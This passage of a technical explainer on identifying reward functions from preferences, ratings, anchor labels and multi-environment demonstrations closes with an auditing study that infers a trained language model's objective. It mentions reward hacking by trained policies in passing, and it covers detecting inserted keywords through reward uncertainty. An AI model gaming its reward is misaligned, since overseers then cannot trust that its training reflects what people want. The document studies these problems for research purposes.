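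Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The assumption about the average answer is weak because annotators know how strong their own preference is but have to guess how many other people share it. If 95% of people share a mild preference, recording it as 75% reduces the fitted gap from 2.9 to 1.1.

An "equal" option can also distinguish annotators who have no preference from annotators who disagree, which is not possible from forced choices alone. If, as in an earlier example, 46.2% of annotators always picked A and the others had no preference, 53.8% of the answers would be ties. If the annotators instead had firm but opposing preferences, there would be almost no ties.

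People may also find two responses hard to compare because each is better in a different way. For example, C may be more complete than A but harder to read. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add the answer "incomparable" for such cases and learn a separate reward for each objective. Treating the pair as a tie would hide the conflict between the objectives.

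Their approach requires the developer to know the number of objectives, and it assumes that judges answer "incomparable" because the objectives conflict, not out of confusion. It also introduces a new ambiguity, because swapping two objectives throughout the model leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Someone still has to decide how much each objective matters.

### How strong the preference is

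A single forced choice doesn't show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* infers the strength from indirect signals, such as how quickly a judge answered or how many judges agreed. Because some people always answer quickly, the method compares signals only within groups, such as one judge's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group by apparent strength and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences. Under suitable assumptions, a ranking of reward gaps identifies the reward function up to a constant and a positive scale factor.

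In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data. In a test on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, using agreement between judges as the signal raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points.

Agreement among judges was the most useful signal, but it requires several judges per pair, which is expensive unless the developer would have collected those labels anyway. Response times did not help, perhaps because judges also had to answer other questions about each pair. Judges' ratings of each preference as clear or slight added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, even random strength rankings beat the main baseline, so some of the improvement there came from the form of the loss.

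Ratings measure strength more directly. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add to each comparison the difference between the two responses' ratings. One of their methods adds this term to the DPO loss:

(rating gap − implicit reward gap)² / (2V),

where V is the variance of the errors in the rating gaps.

Accurate ratings of reward gaps help most when the gaps are large. In the earlier gamble, a win was worth either 11 or 9, and annotators would have needed thousands of comparisons to tell which. If ratings of the gap are correct on average and have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 16 ratings has a standard error of 0.25, small enough to tell the two values apart easily. Viano and colleagues prove more generally that, with accurate ratings, their guarantee avoids a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.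 This factor affects every known method that uses only comparisons, though they note that collecting new responses during training can also make it less important.

The guarantee still depends on coverage. If the dataset contains only responses A and B, even perfect ratings of them provide no information about c.

Viano and colleagues tested their methods on three language models and two benchmarks. One method came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. When they swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30% of the pairs, performance fell quickly if training relied heavily on the ratings but hardly changed if it relied on them less. Another of their methods still beat DPO when half the pairs had no rating. However, the ratings came from GPT-4, and Viano and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to collect than comparisons and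 can be noisier.

### Judging a response on its own

Rating gaps, like comparisons, determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Judging responses one at a time can fix this constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for each response. They record whether its quality reaches a lower threshold τ₁, such as "acceptable", and a higher threshold τ₂, such as "good".

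The reward model describes each response by a Gaussian distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, where s represents disagreement between judges. Comparisons alone cannot identify r and s. For example, multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leaves all the win rates unchanged.

Two anchors provide the missing information. The share of judges who say that a response reaches threshold τₖ is Φ((r − τₖ)/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If zₖ is Φ⁻¹ of that share, then

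s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, and that 84.1% of judges call A acceptable and 50% call it good. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so A's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69.1% call C acceptable and 50% call it good, C also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2. The "good" threshold alone would not distinguish A from C.

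Anchors can therefore determine the reward of C without a comparison between C and A, but someone still has to label C. The thresholds must also mean the same thing to every judge and for every prompt. If judges are stricter about recipes than about poems, the model will underrate recipes.

The paper also proves that the estimation error shrinks at the rate n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the comparison dataset or the anchor dataset, whichever is smaller, d is the number of features, and α measures how smooth the true functions are. With α = 1 and 1,000 features, halving this error bound would take 2¹⁰⁰² times as much data. The bound is therefore useless in practice for a typical language model, though the method may still work well.

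The experiments used four datasets in which several judges had compared each pair. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for a Gaussian model without anchors and 78.4% to 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, one anchored model scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. In tests with a smaller model, half the anchor labels were enough to beat nearly all the baselines. Policies trained with anchored reward models improved steadily during reinforcement learning, without the reward hacking described earlier.

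The anchor labels came from an existing reward model and from DeepSeek language models, not from people. The baselines did not receive this extra information, so the anchored models may have done better partly because they learned from stronger models, not only because the anchors identified the variance.

### Observing behaviour in several environments

In multi-step tasks, demonstrations in a second environment can rule out much of the potential shaping that demonstrations in one environment leave undetermined. In the earlier detour example, the shaping cancelled at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.8, so an expert's behaviour at 0.8 would help identify the correct reward function.

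*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a condition under which two environments are enough. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be their discount factors, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over the next state s′ after action a in state s. A change in the reward goes unnoticed in both environments if there are functions w₁ and w₂ such that

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action. If this equation holds only for constant functions, the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant. The paper concludes that two environments are typically enough.

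*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the condition into a necessary and sufficient test. With |S| states, the linear system for two experts must have rank 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. Two identical environments always fail this test, but environments that differ only in their discount factors sometimes pass.

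These results assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factors. They also assume that the expert has the same reward function in both environments and acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. People may not meet these conditions, particularly if what they want changes with their circumstances.

Economists often assume the reward of one action in each state instead of using data from a second environment. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observed choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may make wrong predictions in a new environment.

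One can always fit a person's behaviour by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If a commuter crosses a bridge to get to work, this reward function implies that the commuter likes crossing the bridge, so it would wrongly predict that the commuter still prefers the bridge after the office moves.

When a language model answers a single prompt, there are no later states, so different dynamics or discount factors cannot narrow the set of rewards. A developer can instead change which responses people choose between, for example by offering response C.

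### Inferring the objective of a trained model

An outside auditor may have access to a trained language model but not to its reward function. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *The Alignment Auditor*, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained copies of language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then had each original model and its trained copy continue the same prompts, and treated the trained copy's continuation as the preferred one in each pair. From these comparisons, they inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, each a weighted sum of text features.

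They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the weights' covariance matrix. Their approximation treats the weights as independent, so this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the measure was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, each starting from the previous round's result. If the features have the 2,048 dimensions of that model's hidden states, the typical variance of a weight was about 29% lower after five rounds. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five.

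Splitting the same data into rounds adds no information, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same result either way. The lower figure must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation.

The total can also fall while an important ambiguity remains. In the earlier linear example, c = 2 + w₂ once the win rate has fixed w₁ at 1. More comparisons of A with B would keep reducing the variance of w₁, and therefore the log-determinant, without changing the variance of w₂. An auditor who cares about C needs to know the variance of C's reward, not just the total for all the weights.

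As a final test, Bou and colleagues trained the original model with the average inferred reward function. With the reward function from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing incoherent fragments. With those from later rounds, its text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. The later reward functions were therefore good enough for this training task, but we can't conclude that lower ambiguity alone caused the improvement, because the later rounds had also used more data.

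The inferred distribution can also help an auditor decide what data to collect next. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some of the prompts. The variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from normal ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

Bou and colleagues suggest using this uncertainty to choose further comparisons. An auditor could then select C if its features differ from those of A and B. But if C contains a mistake that the features do not capture, its reward may appear certain even though nobody has judged C.
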